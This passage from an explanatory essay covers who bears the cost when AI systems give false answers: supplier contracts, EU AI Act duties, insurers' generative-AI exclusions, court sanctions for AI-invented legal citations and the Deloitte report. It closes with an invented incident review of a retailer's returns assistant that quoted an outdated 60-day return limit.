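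A retailer with some bargaining power should ask its suppliers for further commitments before anything goes wrong, such as keeping logs for a fixed period, announcing new model versions and helping with reruns. It could also agree with them in advance on how to divide the cost of a shared error and on what counts as a working retriever, which the search company would otherwise dispute.

The EU's AI Act also requires some suppliers to share information. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation that explains its capabilities and limitations. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires instructions for deployers that include the expected accuracy. Article 25 requires the provider of such a system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act.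 Like the Act's logging duties, Articles 13 and 25 do not apply yet and would not normally cover a returns assistant.

Article 53 already applies to new models and could help the retailer. If the developer had tested its model on dated pages and left the poor results out of the documentation, the retailer could argue that it had chosen the model on incomplete information. But the Act does not require the developer to hand over the logs for a particular answer or to share the cost of a mistake.

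### Insurance

A retailer that can't recover the money from its suppliers may turn to its insurer. A standard American general liability policy covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that many insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI. One of them, *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, with no exception for careful companies. An insurer could argue that the exclusion applies even when the model accurately repeated a false document, so proving that the document was at fault might not help the policyholder.

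Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes two more exclusions. One also excludes bodily injury and property damage, and the other excludes both from cover for products and completed work. Either could leave the health app without cover for its user's burnt ankle. A general liability policy would not cover the coat claim even without these exclusions, because the customer lost only money. The retailer would need errors and omissions insurance, which covers financial losses from mistakes in a company's services.

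Liability insurance may also exclude AI. In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for errors and omissions, directors' and fiduciary policies. The exclusion applies to content the policyholder creates with AI and to any failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consultant who unknowingly passed on a subcontractor's AI-written report could lose cover.

Nobody knows yet how widely insurers will use these exclusions. Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt some version quickly in most types of policy. But she also sees reasons for them to hold back, since businesses use AI everywhere and a policy that excludes it is less attractive.

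Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, warns that each type of policy may exclude a different part of an AI loss, leaving a company with several policies but no cover. Some insurers sell policies that expressly include AI errors, but these are new and not yet common. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on one from the start-up Armilla, sold through Lloyd's of London, which might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. To claim, a retailer would need to have measured its assistant's accuracy before the drop, and it would get nothing for errors at the normal rate.

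### Professionals who pass the answer on

The last person to handle a false answer is often a user who repeats it under their own name. The best records of this come from courts, because judges write decisions when someone cites a case that doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects decisions from around the world on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put his total at 712 in December 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by late November 2026. The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. The later figures may still rise as more decisions are found.

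Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the American entries in October. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Of the lawyers' entries, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Many entries are only warnings or orders to explain.

The largest sum was $110,204. According to Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), an Oregon court charged $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, a total of $15,500, and the other side's legal fees made up the rest. Courts also punish lawyers for what they do after someone notices the fabrications. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers for six months and fined them $2,500 each, mainly because they had not been candid about using AI.

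These courts spend little time on the cause. In about 80% of the lawyers' entries, the database doesn't name the tool. One federal appeals court admonished a lawyer for citing three nonexistent cases. It didn't decide whether AI had produced them, because citing them broke the professional rules either way. Rule 11 has the same effect in federal trial courts. A lawyer who presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Only asking the chatbot whether its case is real does not meet that standard, as a 2023 case involving two New York lawyers showed.

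The rule makes sense because a lawyer can usually look up a case in a few minutes, and the client and the judge rely on the lawyer to do it. The lawyer can still catch the error this way when the tool is at fault.

In May 2025, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics challenged an article that Anthropic's expert witness had cited. Anthropic's lawyers explained that the article was real, and that they had given the link to Claude, Anthropic's own model, and asked it to format the citation. Claude returned the right link, journal and year but the wrong title and authors, and the lawyers' manual check missed this. The model clearly introduced the error, though the explanation does not establish whether it had read the linked page or filled in the details from its weights. The judge did not need to settle that question to strike out part of the expert's statement.

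Other professions follow similar rules. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a report on automated welfare penalties to the Australian government for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found that the report cited nonexistent publications and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The department said the recommendations had not changed. A client that pays a consultant for expertise can reasonably expect a person to have checked the references. An indemnity limited to intellectual property would not have covered Deloitte's loss.

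### When this is unfair

The rule is fair to people who had the time and means to check, but many of those in Charlotin's database did not. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, calls it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many people who can't afford a lawyer. Judges usually treat them more gently. Charlotin's entries from the last nine days of April 2026 list a warning for more than half of the people representing themselves. But some face more than a warning. An Iowa appeals court, for example, treated one litigant's arguments as abandoned because the authorities supporting them were invalid.

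Lawyers who pay for a specialist tool also have a reasonable complaint. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieve real documents. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer used such a tool to draft two briefs that contained three invented quotations and misstated two real cases. The court credited his prompt and candid response but removed him from the case and denied him payment for the appeal. He could have caught the mistakes by reading the cases, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible to the court and his client. That doesn't settle whether the vendor should bear part of his loss, especially if its advertising led him to trust the tool.

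Some users don't choose to use AI. A British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court in 2026, and *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI answer in an ordinary web search. She still had to check it, since a search result is not a law report. The case for blaming the user is much weaker when an employer requires staff to use an AI assistant and gives them 20 seconds to approve each answer. The employer has made proper checking impossible and should bear the cost, even if an employee's name is on the answer.

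Private users are unlikely to recover their losses from the developer. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's consumer terms cap its liability at the last 12 months' payments or $100. If a user repeats a chatbot's false accusation to others, the person accused may be able to sue the user for defamation, and $100 would cover little of the damages.

### Many hands and the nearest person

The employee with 20 seconds per answer is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on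 the pilots' errors, though automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at altitude and then returned control to them in an emergency.

Blame can also become so diffuse that nobody accepts any. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and could control, and blaming the organisation as a whole, because that lets each member escape blame.

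Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extend the problem from one organisation to several in *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023). The result then depends on how the companies' services work together. Thompson's questions are also harder to ask, because the retailer can interview its own web editor but not the engineers who trained the model.

An internal review can easily blame the model or the last employee to edit the content. The model is easy to blame because everyone knows that models make mistakes, the supplier isn't in the room, and no colleague gets into trouble. But if the retailer's review concludes that "the AI hallucinated", the old page stays in the document store and the next customer gets the same answer. The employee is easy to blame because their name is in the editing history. A review can guard against both errors by naming the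 tests that would rule out the model or the employee as the cause, and running them before anyone writes a conclusion. It should also keep discipline out of the meeting, because staff who fear punishment will not volunteer that they knew about the old page.

### A review of the 60-day answer

The review itself can be short. This one is invented, but it uses the rates from the returns example:

On March 3, the assistant told a customer that she had 60 days to return a coat, but the limit had been 30 days since February 1. In 200 reruns of her question, the assistant gave the false answer 180 times.

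The shop has refunded $200. The logs show that 140 other customers received the same answer. The head of customer service will write to them by March 12, and the shop will accept their returns for 60 days.

| Part | Finding | Owner | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Without the old page, the false answer falls from 90% to 2% | Head of web content | Delete the page; give every policy page an expiry date | March 10 for the page, March 31 for the dates |
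| Retriever | With the ranking corrected, it falls to 20% | Manager of the search contract | Turn on date filtering; check whether the contract supports a claim | March 17 |
| Model | With a model that heeds dates, it falls to 50% | Head of product | Test two other models on 100 policy questions, then keep or replace this one | April 14 |
| Display | Nothing checks deadlines before the customer sees them | Head of customer-service software | Show the deadline from the order record instead of the model's text | March 24 |
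| Training data | Not traced, because deleting the page removes nearly all the false answers | Head of product | No action unless the claim returns | None |

The head of product will rerun the question 380 times on April 15. If no answer contains "60 days", the true rate of that answer is probably below 1%, and the review closes. Otherwise, it reopens.

In a real review, each owner would be a named person, since a task assigned to a whole team is easily left undone. The owner doesn't have to be the person at fault. For example, the manager of the search contract did not write the ranking software, but somebody at the retailer has to get it fixed.

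The editing history shows that a junior web editor published the new policy on February 1 and left the old page in place. Her checklist had a step for publishing a policy but none for removing the old one. The head of web content should add that step, because a reprimand would not stop the next editor from leaving an old page up.
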